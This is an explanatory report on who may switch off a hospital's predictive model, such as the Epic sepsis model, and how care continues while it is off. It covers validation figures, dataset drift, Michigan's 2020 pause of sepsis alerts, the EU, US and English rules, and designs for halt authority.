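# Who may switch off a hospital's predictive model, and how care continues when it is off

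## Predictive models in hospitals and why one may have to be switched off

A hospital predictive model is software that estimates a patient's risk from data in their record. Staff usually see the estimate as a score or an alert. Hospitals use these models to warn of sepsis (a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), deterioration on the ward and readmission after discharge. The software usually runs inside the electronic health record, the system staff use to chart care and place orders, and it can score every patient in the hospital even if no one requests it.

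In 2024, 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a data brief from the federal office for health technology policy. The brief counts older statistical methods as well as machine learning, and its figures are estimates based on hospitals' own answers to a survey with a 51% response rate. Use varied widely, from 96% of the largest hospitals to 59% of those with fewer than 100 beds, and from 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system to 37% of independent ones. Among the users, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record system, so a hospital that wants to stop a model will often be stopping software it did not write. The brief reports that 79% of users checked models after launch, but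 only 58% checked all or most of them. It does not report how many hospitals have decided who can turn a model off.

### From the record to the bedside

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-system company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the original version as a penalized logistic regression, which is a fairly simple thing. Imagine a patient two days after surgery. A nurse charts a temperature of 38.7 °C and a fast pulse, and the laboratory posts a raised white cell count. The software gives each such value a weight that the developers fixed in advance, adds up the weighted values to get a sum z, and converts the sum into a risk:

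risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the patient's values and the b's are the weights. "Penalized" means that the developers kept the weights small while fitting them, so that the model would not reflect chance patterns in the training data. At the hospitals in the 2026 study, the software repeated the calculation every 15 minutes.

The model outputs a score from 0 to 100. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a physician who headed the committee for clinical AI at the university's health system, explained that the score is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's inpatient wards set the alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals chose 5 or 6. An alert goes out only when the score reaches the threshold. A nurse then goes to the bedside, checks whether the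 patient looks infected, and decides whether to call a physician, who may order blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics.

A hospital that sets the threshold at 6 has deliberately chosen a low number, accepting many false alerts in exchange for fewer missed cases. If the score is accurate, 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours.

### What a validation measures

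A few quantities determine whether that exchange is a good one. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. For example, about 6 in 100 of the patients who score 6 should develop sepsis. Researchers also quote the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, where guessing would give 50%.

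Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues evaluated the original Epic model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, they reviewed the records of 27,697 patients over ten months of 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those patients' 38,455 hospitalizations. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, yet it sent alerts on 18% of hospitalized patients. Its positive predictive value was 12%. According to Singh in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff who looked only at each patient's first alert would still evaluate eight people to find one with sepsis. The area under the curve was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

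Some of that gap arises because the two groups defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, while Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received. Timing also matters, because the original model took antibiotics as an input, and a physician who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool looks accurate when researchers include predictions made after tests or treatment had begun, by which time a warning is of little use.

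Positive predictive value has a property that matters for everything that follows: it depends on how common the condition is, even when the model itself stays the same. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves alone) and p for the share of patients who have the condition. Then

positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)).

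The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83 at Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients studied had sepsis. With these figures, the formula gives 13% as the share of alerts that are correct, which is what Wong and colleagues observed in 2026. If about 2% of patients had had sepsis, only 7% of alerts would have been correct with the same model and threshold.

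A model's validated conditions are the patients, data sources, definitions and workflow in which someone tested it and found it acceptable. These conditions are narrow enough that a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases in the 2026 study, the second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even after each site had tuned the model on its own past patients.

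### How the data move away from the model

Dataset shift, or drift, is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, uses the term only for differences that make a model perform worse. It sorts the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. Someone deciding whether to stop a model may find it more useful to ask what has changed in the data.

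A model's predictions can get worse when the patients change, such as when a hospital merges with another, opens a cancer ward, or starts using the model on people unlike those it was trained on. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is hard to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

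A model can lose accuracy when the patients stay the same but the hospital changes how it records or measures their data. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced the data management program CareVue with MetaVision, because the new program stored identical measurements in a slightly different form. Researchers repaired the model by changing how they fed it the data.

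The third possibility is that the relationship between an entry in the record and the outcome has changed. An example from the same collection is troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Older laboratory tests were positive almost only in heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in other conditions too, so a model that learned to treat detectable troponin as a heart attack will now also raise the alarm for patients with those conditions.

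That example is also a change in measurement. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than alone. It also warns that watching only the inputs can miss a shift, because two sets of data can look alike and still differ in ways that affect the model.

Slow drift can reduce a model's accuracy only modestly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the older model missed one more case among the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Few people on a ward would notice a change that small, but they did notice the drift in the spring of 2020.

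### The Michigan pause

The University of Michigan paused the Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. Nurses had reported that there were far too many alerts, and Singh later said the level "felt untenable" to them.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined whether alerts had increased at Michigan and elsewhere. They gathered the model's scores from November 2019 to late April 2020 at four health systems: Michigan, New York University Langone Health, Mass General Brigham and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at all of them, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day,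 so 9% of patients had an alert. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, while daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363, or 21% of patients. Two weeks later the share was 23%. Larger hospitals generally saw the rise, while results at smaller ones varied.

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but the study cannot show whether the alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed healthier patients and left a sicker group. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The remaining rise, to 21%, needs about 410 additional alerts a day, or 17 per hospital, and those must have come from patients whose records looked worse. Many of them probably were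 sicker, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died. An alert on such a patient could be correct about the danger and still set off a routine built for bacterial sepsis, which may not have been the right response to a viral disease.

Singh also co-wrote an earlier account of the same event, a July 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which describes it differently. They wrote that the hospital had "deactivated" the model because of "spurious alerting" as the pandemic changed its patients. They held that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that this led the hospital's clinical AI governing committee to "decommission" the model. The November account, which gave the alert count, used the words "paused" and "overalerting" and said only that dataset shift *could* have caused the increase.

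"Spurious" is a claim about the alerts' accuracy, for which the letter gives no measurements, while "overalerting" is a claim about workload, which the count supports. To act on the first claim, a hospital needs evidence that the model has gone wrong. To act on the second, it only needs evidence that nurses are getting more alerts than they can answer, which can happen even when the model is working as designed. The later account is more careful and is the better one to rely on. It also fits the validation on data from 2018 and 2019, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so the model was already performing poorly before COVID-19.

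The letter is the firmest source on who decided to pause the alerts. It attributes the decision to the governing committee, which was chaired by one of the letter's authors, almost certainly Singh, the only one from Michigan. Neither publication nor the university's article describes what the nurses used in place of the alerts, who could have ordered the pause if the committee had been slow to meet, or on what terms the alerts might return. The extent of the pause is also unclear. The text of the November study states that the university paused alerts, but a caption states that it paused the model, so the model may or may not have kept producing scores that staff could not see.

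The alerts later returned. Wong and colleagues reported in 2026 that all four of their study sites, including Michigan, had used the original model to trigger alerts until they moved to the second version. Michigan's data from the second version begin in November 2024. None of these accounts gives a date for the alerts' return or mentions retraining the paused model. Elsewhere, by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

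### What a halt takes away

When a drifted model stays on, nurses spend time on patients who do not need them, learn to dismiss the alert, and may feel reassured about patients it does not flag. The harm from turning it off is harder to see, but sepsis can kill within hours, and overworked staff can miss it. Some models appear to help, and Scientific American reported on one that had helped doctors and nurses treat sepsis in working hospitals. But Wong and colleagues noted in their 2021 count that sepsis warning systems as a class had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. The loss from turning one off therefore depends on the model. Based on 2018 and 2019 figures, turning off the original Epic model would lose the warning in one of every three sepsis hospitalizations and spare staff about seven fruitless evaluations for each case found.

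That calculation assumes that without the model, staff would work as they did before it arrived, but they may not. A ward may have dropped its older screening routine when the alerts came in, and clinicians can lose practice at a task they have handed over. In the 2026 study, the cleanest test would have been to run both versions silently, side by side, with the alerts off. The researchers could not do this because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care". Until the changeover, the hospitals were using the original model. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

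## What laws, regulators and accreditors require

No federal rule required the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts in 2020, and none clearly requires a US hospital to pause a predictive model today. A European Union law will sometimes require it, but hospitals do not have to comply yet. Other relevant rules and standards cover reporting, discrimination or general risk management, and they mostly leave hospitals to decide who can stop which model.

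### The European Union's duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer. If the model is high-risk under the Act, the provider must build in a way to stop it, and the hospital must give people the authority to do so.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard its output in a particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Clinicians can already disregard an output, since a nurse can look at a patient and decide that the alert is wrong. Stopping the system affects every patient the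 model scores, and few hospitals would want every nurse to have that power.

The term "safe state" suits a machine better than a warning system. A robot arm that stops moving is usually safe. When a sepsis model stops, the screen shows no alert, just as it would for a low-risk patient, so a nurse who doesn't know the model is off may be falsely reassured. The article does not define a safe state for such software, so the hospital and the vendor will have to agree on what staff see when the model is off.

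*Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. On a plain reading, an analyst who sees a model failing but must wait for next month's committee meeting before acting lacks that authority. The hospital may otherwise organize the work as it likes. The article does not require the overseer to be a clinician, or require anyone to be available at night.

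A hospital must suspend use of the system if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale) without undue delay. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product-safety law, where risk means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's intended purpose.

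This standard requires little evidence but is vague about how much harm is enough. Had the article applied at Michigan in 2020, the nurses' complaints would arguably have been sufficient reason to suspend the system without proof that the alerts were wrong, although the hospital could have argued that too many alerts are a nuisance and not a danger. The Act sets no numerical threshold that would settle the matter. It also refers only to suspending use of the system, not to halting it on one ward or for one group of patients.

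If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The text does not expressly require the hospital to suspend the model at that point, but an incident in which the model harmed someone would usually give the hospital reason to think that the model presents a risk.

Some of the article's other duties matter long before anyone reaches for a stop button:

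- The hospital must use the system according to its instructions. If those limit a model to adult inpatients, running it on children is already a breach, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- It must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the same instructions, so vague instructions make for vague monitoring.
- Where it controls the input data, it must keep them relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A new laboratory test or charting program can therefore become a compliance problem as well as a technical one.
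- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. If the vendor hosts the logs, the hospital will need a contract that gives it access.

### Which hospital models the Act covers

Most hospital prediction software that the Act covers will be covered because it is a medical device. EU device law generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means the manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, an outside organization that assesses devices. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the high-risk conditions. The simplest class I devices do not, and neither do devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption.

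A teaching hospital that buys a deterioration score must comply with Article 26, but one that writes its own score and runs it under the in-house exemption generally need not, even though that model may well have had less outside scrutiny. There is little safety reason to treat the two differently when the data drift, so a hospital would do well to apply the same halt procedure to both.

The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including systems for triaging patients in emergency care. A model that ranks arrivals in the emergency department could therefore come under the Act even if no notified body is involved. If the hospital built the model itself, it would then be both the provider and the deployer, and would have to supply the stopping mechanism.

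None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, including medical devices.

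The Act will apply to a system already on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of that type and model has gone on sale. A hospital could therefore install a sepsis model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, because the vendor first sold the same design in 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which will affect public hospitals if national law treats them as authorities. For other systems, the exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid significant changes to old designs, which is a bad incentive for software that loses accuracy as hospitals change.

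### What could still change in Europe

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and the Commission must specify the limits by 2 August 2027. For medical devices, the Commission could use this power to narrow the provider's duty under Article 14 to build in a means of stopping the system, but not the hospital's duty to suspend use, because the power does not cover Article 26.

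A separate proposal could remove that duty altogether. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the revision would make device law the primary framework for AI devices by moving them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's product list (Annex I). Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 26 is not among them.

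Legislators considered the same move during the Omnibus negotiations and rejected it. The industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, was disappointed that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The adopted regulation moved only machinery to Section B. But the device proposal is a separate bill, and the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) still listed it as pending in March 2026. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that the proposal would require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules for devices. Those requirements mostly concern the product, so it is unclear whether anything like the hospital's duty to suspend would survive. A hospital preparing for 2028 should therefore build the arrangement because it needs one, and treat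 the legal deadline as provisional.

### Federal rules in the United States

US law focuses on the software as a product. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information about the patient to support a health professional's decision, and it must not analyze medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

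The last condition for exemption, that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, is the hardest for a sepsis alert to meet. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision support and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Time pressure still counts against an exemption. A nurse who gets an urgent sepsis alarm has little chance to examine how the software produced it, and the agency has treated such alarms as devices. A readmission score that a discharge planner reads over several days has a stronger case for exemption, provided the planner's clinical colleagues can see the basis for the score.

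FDA guidance is not binding, and the agency does not pursue every product that meets the definition. The legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (*JAMA*, January 2026) that the agency has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated tools with no physician involved, and that it would need a much larger budget to cover all health care AI. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift, but that request creates no duties for hospitals.

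Whether a model is a device matters to the hospital mainly because of reporting duties. Under 21 CFR part 803, a hospital that becomes aware of information reasonably suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it must report to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Both reports are due within 10 work days after the day the hospital becomes aware. The hospital must also send the FDA an annual summary of these reports. The regulation allows, but does not require, the hospital to report a malfunction that hurt no one.

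These rules are much easier to apply to a broken infusion pump than to a prediction. A patient might die of sepsis after a model gave them low scores all night. If the model misses most cases, as the original Epic model did, low scores were normal for it, and the patient might have died even with an alert. But the regulation covers a device that *may* have been a factor, and a nurse might have checked the patient sooner without the reassuring scores. The hospital needs someone to decide within 10 work days whether the model may have been a factor, and that person needs access to the scores it produced. Part 803 does not require the hospital to stop using the device in the meantime.

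The nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, covers any tool that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, whether or not the tool is a device. It applies to health programs that receive federal funds, including nearly every hospital. Since May 2025, a hospital has had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Halting a model for the affected patients may be a reasonable way to reduce that risk, but the rule does not require a hospital to do so or to report a halt to anyone.

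A hospital can tell that a model has left its validated conditions only if it knows what they were. Since January 2025, a rule from the federal health technology office has required developers of certified record systems to give users information about any predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its known limits, and how they tested and maintain it. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements. A hospital that depends on the disclosures should check whether the proposal has become final. Either way, it can require the same disclosures in its vendor contract.

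### Voluntary guidance from accreditors and NIST

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group with industry members. The two organizations said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. According to Palmieri and colleagues' summary, hospitals should set up a governance committee with clinical, technical and legal expertise, test models on local data, and keep monitoring them after launch, most closely where they are nearest to patient care. Hospitals should also report AI activities and adverse events to their governing boards, and report safety events confidentially to independent bodies.

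None of the seven headings covers switching a model off. The committee's oversight of a tool's life cycle comes closest, since it presumably includes the end of that cycle. The omission is strange because the guidance expects hospitals to check continuously for drift, and a hospital that finds drift will need someone who can act on it.

Palmieri and colleagues reported that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill public and private insurers. The guidance may still have legal weight, because courts deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care may look to guidance from reputable bodies. A physician might also use it to argue that the hospital is responsible for a faulty tool. That argument would probably be hard to rebut if the hospital's own dashboard had shown the model failing for weeks and nobody had stopped it.

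Small hospitals can fairly object that they have no one to test a model independently, so many buy ready-made software and trust the vendor. Palmieri and colleagues cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. They think courts may take limited resources into account. But naming a person who can turn a model off costs much less than validating the model, so a lack of resources is a weaker excuse for not naming anyone.

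The most direct text on switching off a model comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. Its voluntary risk management framework covers AI in every industry. Manage 2.4 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organizations to assign this responsibility and for people to understand it. The trigger for switching a system off is broader than the one in EU law, because a model can stop performing as intended before anyone has reason to think it dangerous.

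NIST's companion playbook, *Manage*, lists cases in which deactivation may be necessary, including when a risk exceeds the organization's tolerance and when the organization cannot fix a risk in time or lacks the capacity to fix it. A hospital may face the second case when it finds a fault in a vendor's model and has no access to the code. NIST recommends setting thresholds beforehand and reviewing them regularly.

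NIST also covers what happens after the halt, which Article 26 does not. It says organizations should have standard protocols that limit disruption, possibly with a backup system, and should identify which other processes depend on the system they are turning off. Afterwards they should preserve evidence, look for the root cause and set criteria for putting the system back into use. A separate item in the framework covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems.

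Much of this applies easily to a hospital, but NIST wrote it for banks and car makers as well. The playbook does not specify who should act overnight or how many false alerts are too many. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so a hospital that cites "Manage 2.4" in its policy should record the version and write out what it recommends, in case the numbering changes.

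### England's clinical safety standard

In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 governs how health organizations manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they deploy and use. It is in force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. DCB0160 applies to a predictive model because the model is health IT, so a hospital must follow it whether or not a regression counts as artificial intelligence.

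The organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of clinical risk management. For each system, the organization keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt patients and what the organization has done about it. It also prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. This work continues after launch, including when the system is modified or decommissioned.

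DCB0160 does not expressly give the safety officer the power to turn a system off. The officer oversees the risk assessment, and senior management decides whether to accept the risk. That may be enough where communication is good, but on a weekend when executives are hard to reach, the officer could be convinced that a model is unsafe and still need an executive's agreement to stop it. A hospital could sensibly close this gap in its hazard log by listing "model gives misleading scores after a change in data" as a hazard, with a halt as the control and the name of the person who may order it.

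The table compares the rules on who must be able to stop a model, when, and whom the hospital must tell.

| Rule | Status for hospitals | Who must be able to stop the model | When | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older systems | Overseers with authority, whom the hospital assigns | Reason to consider that the model may present a risk | Provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority, without undue delay |
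| 21 CFR part 803 (US) | Binding, if the model is a device | No one specified | No duty to stop | Deaths: FDA and manufacturer. Serious injuries: manufacturer, or FDA if unknown. Both within 10 work days |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (US) | Binding on recipients of federal health funds | No one specified | No express duty to stop; reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination | No one specified |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (US) | Voluntary | No one specified; a committee oversees the tool's life cycle | Not specified | Governing board; independent safety bodies, voluntarily |
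| NIST Manage 2.4 (US) | Voluntary, under revision | People to whom the organization assigns the responsibility | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | Not specified in this item |
| DCB0160 (England) | Binding | No one specified; a clinical safety officer oversees risk | When the hospital's own assessment finds the risk unacceptable | No outside body specified for a halt |

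## Assigning the authority to halt

Most of the rules leave hospitals to decide who may stop a predictive model. A policy that "clinicians may override the model at any time" does not by itself authorize anyone to stop it, because an override applies to one patient and the software keeps sending alerts about the others.

### Four separate powers

A hospital has to decide who may ignore the model for one patient, who may request a halt, who may order one, and who may carry it out in the software. These decisions and tasks require different knowledge, and one person rarely has all of it.

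Whoever is treating the patient decides whether to ignore an alert. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a framework for doctors who work with AI tools, ties accountability to operational control. Physicians are accountable for their judgment in each case, and institutions for validating a tool locally and monitoring its performance. On that principle, a nurse should never need permission to decide that an alert is wrong.

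A request for a halt is a report that something looks wrong with the model itself. Anyone who sees its output, including a pharmacist or a ward clerk, should be able to request a halt. Staff will soon stop making requests if no one has to answer them within a set time.

A halt leaves a ward, a group of patients or the whole hospital without the model for a while. Whoever orders it has to weigh the harm from bad alerts against the loss of good ones, which requires some knowledge of what is happening beyond a single ward.

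After a halt is ordered, someone has to change a setting in the record system, and few of the people qualified to order the halt would know which one. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, reads the Act as requiring overseers to have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. A medical director with the authority to order a halt may be unable to carry it out at 2 a.m. on a Sunday if the help desk has never heard of the model, while an analyst without that authority may be able to switch the model off during routine maintenance without telling the wards.

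*From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, a proposal for governing medical data, divides the work in a similar way. Clinicians may reject or override an output, healthcare institutions suspend access and preserve evidence, and developers patch the software or roll it back to an earlier version. The hospital still has to name a person whom staff can call to suspend access.

### Who could order a halt

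The table compares eight candidates for the authority to order a halt. Its entries are judgments about what each job usually involves, not research findings, and a hospital should correct them to fit its own staff.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Nights and weekends | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Knows their own patients; sees little of other wards or the data | Immediate | Available | Carries the workload of false alerts |
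| Clinical owner | Knows the condition, the workflow and the model's purpose | Hours | Only with a rota | May have campaigned for the model |
| Technical owner | Knows the data feeds, software changes and monitoring results | Minutes to hours | Only with a rota | May have built or installed the model |
| On-call physician or informatics lead | General; needs a written guide to the model | Minutes | Available | Little stake in the model, but may fear criticism |
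| AI governance committee | Broad, after a briefing | Days to weeks without an emergency procedure | Unavailable | Approved the model |
| Executive | Knows the wider consequences, not the details | Hours | Often on call | Answers for the budget and the hospital's reputation |
| Vendor | Knows the software and may hear from other hospitals | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Sells the model |
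| Automatic rule | Limited to what it measures | Seconds to minutes | Available | Depends on who set the limits |

The people who know a model best tend to have the most invested in it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, notes that hospitals commonly call the person who understands the affected workflow the "business owner or champion". A champion may have spent two years getting the model approved, and will be tempted to wait for another week of data before stopping it.

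Moving the decision up to an executive may not remove the conflict. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, describes an emerging post, the Chief Health AI Officer. This officer would vet new models, manage existing ones and monitor their performance, possibly phasing out those that do badly. Having one office do all of this is convenient, but that office would often be judging its own earlier choices.

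The on-call physician or informatics lead is a fairly good choice compared with the other candidates. This person can be reached at any hour, has clinical standing, and probably had no part in buying the model. They lack knowledge of the particular model, but a hospital can supply much of that on a single page.

### Committee, officer, clinician or automatic rule

A committee brings together the people best able to decide whether to halt a model. It can hear from nurses, data analysts and lawyers, and no single member has to take the blame. Michigan's governing committee decided to halt a model in 2020, although the published accounts do not show how long the decision took.

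The weakness of a committee is delay. If it meets monthly and a model can fail on any day, the average wait is about 15 days. In the count of 24 hospitals in 2020, alerts rose by roughly 17 a day at the average hospital. At that rate, nurses would have to answer about 255 additional alerts during a 15-day wait, whether or not the alerts are right. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) accordingly recommends oversight with real authority and frequent meetings. A hospital can also let three members decide by telephone, which in effect replaces the committee with a small on-call group.

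If one named officer has the power to halt the model, the hospital doesn't have to wait for a decision while that officer is at work. But someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for only 24% of the week's 168 hours, so a hospital with no deputy has no one to order a halt for the other 76%. The decision also depends on one person's nerve and opinion of the model.

The argument for letting any clinician stop the model is that bedside staff often notice trouble first, as Michigan's nurses did, and have the least reason to defend the purchase. But a nurse sees too few patients to tell a failing model from one that is working. About 12% of the patients whom the original Epic model flagged had sepsis. If a nurse checks ten flagged patients, the chance that none has sepsis is 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, even when the model is working as well as it did in validation.

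The number of people with the power matters as well. If each of n clinicians has a small chance q of stopping the model needlessly in a given week, and they act independently, the chance of at least one needless stop is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 400 nurses independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering a needless hospital-wide halt in a given week, the chance that at least one does so is 33%, which means a needless halt about every three weeks. These halts are frequent because there are many nurses, even though each is very cautious. Bedside staff should have an unrestricted right to ignore alerts and request a halt, but only someone who can compare reports from several wards should order a hospital-wide halt.

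An automatic rule works at any hour and does not depend on a person being willing to halt the model. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for software that coordinates clinical care, includes an automated "circuit breaker". A monitor tracks drift, alert fatigue, safety interventions and differences between patient groups, and its readings determine how much the software may do without a person. The model and the clinical guideline stay the same, and the system records each change in the software's autonomy so that an auditor can follow it. Exceptions still go to a human reviewer, such as a clinician or pharmacist.

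A sepsis model has little independence to take away because a nurse already checks each alert, so the equivalent would be to hide the alerts. Doing so automatically is risky. A rule that stopped the model when the share of patients with an alert doubled would have stopped it in the spring of 2020, when hospitals were full of unusually sick people and no one had shown that the alerts were wrong. Automatic stops are easier to justify for unmistakable faults, such as laboratory results no longer reaching the model. Even then, the software must page someone who can tell the wards that the model is off.

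### One person to pause, several to restart

A hospital can combine these designs by letting one on-call person pause the model but requiring a wider group to approve its return. This is because the on-call person acts quickly on thin evidence, while the group has time to find out what happened.

Whether a pause is worth ordering depends on more than the chance that the model is failing. Let p be that chance. Let H be the harm per day from leaving a failing model on, and L the loss per day from turning a sound one off. If the on-call person waits, a failing model stays on for W days until the group can stop it. If the on-call person pauses needlessly, a sound model stays off for R days until the group restores it. Pausing is the better choice when

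p·H·W > (1 − p)·L·R.

If H and L are equal and the group can meet the next day in either case, the on-call person should pause the model when it is more likely than not to be failing. If a failing model does three times as much daily harm as the absence of a sound one, a 25% chance that it is failing is enough to pause it.

Now suppose that H and L are equal and an emergency meeting could stop the model within a day, but a restart has to wait an average of 15 days for the monthly committee. The on-call person would need to be 94% sure before pausing. No one will know these quantities in the middle of the night, but a slow restart still makes a quick pause hard to justify. A hospital that adopts the asymmetric rule therefore needs a restart group that can convene quickly, which is easy to overlook when discussion focuses on stopping.

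The rule can fairly be criticized because it will produce needless pauses, and each may deprive a patient of an early warning. The best response is to keep pauses short. Every pause should have a review date, and the hospital should count how many turn out to have been unnecessary. A hospital that never has an unnecessary pause has probably made its staff too reluctant to pause the model.

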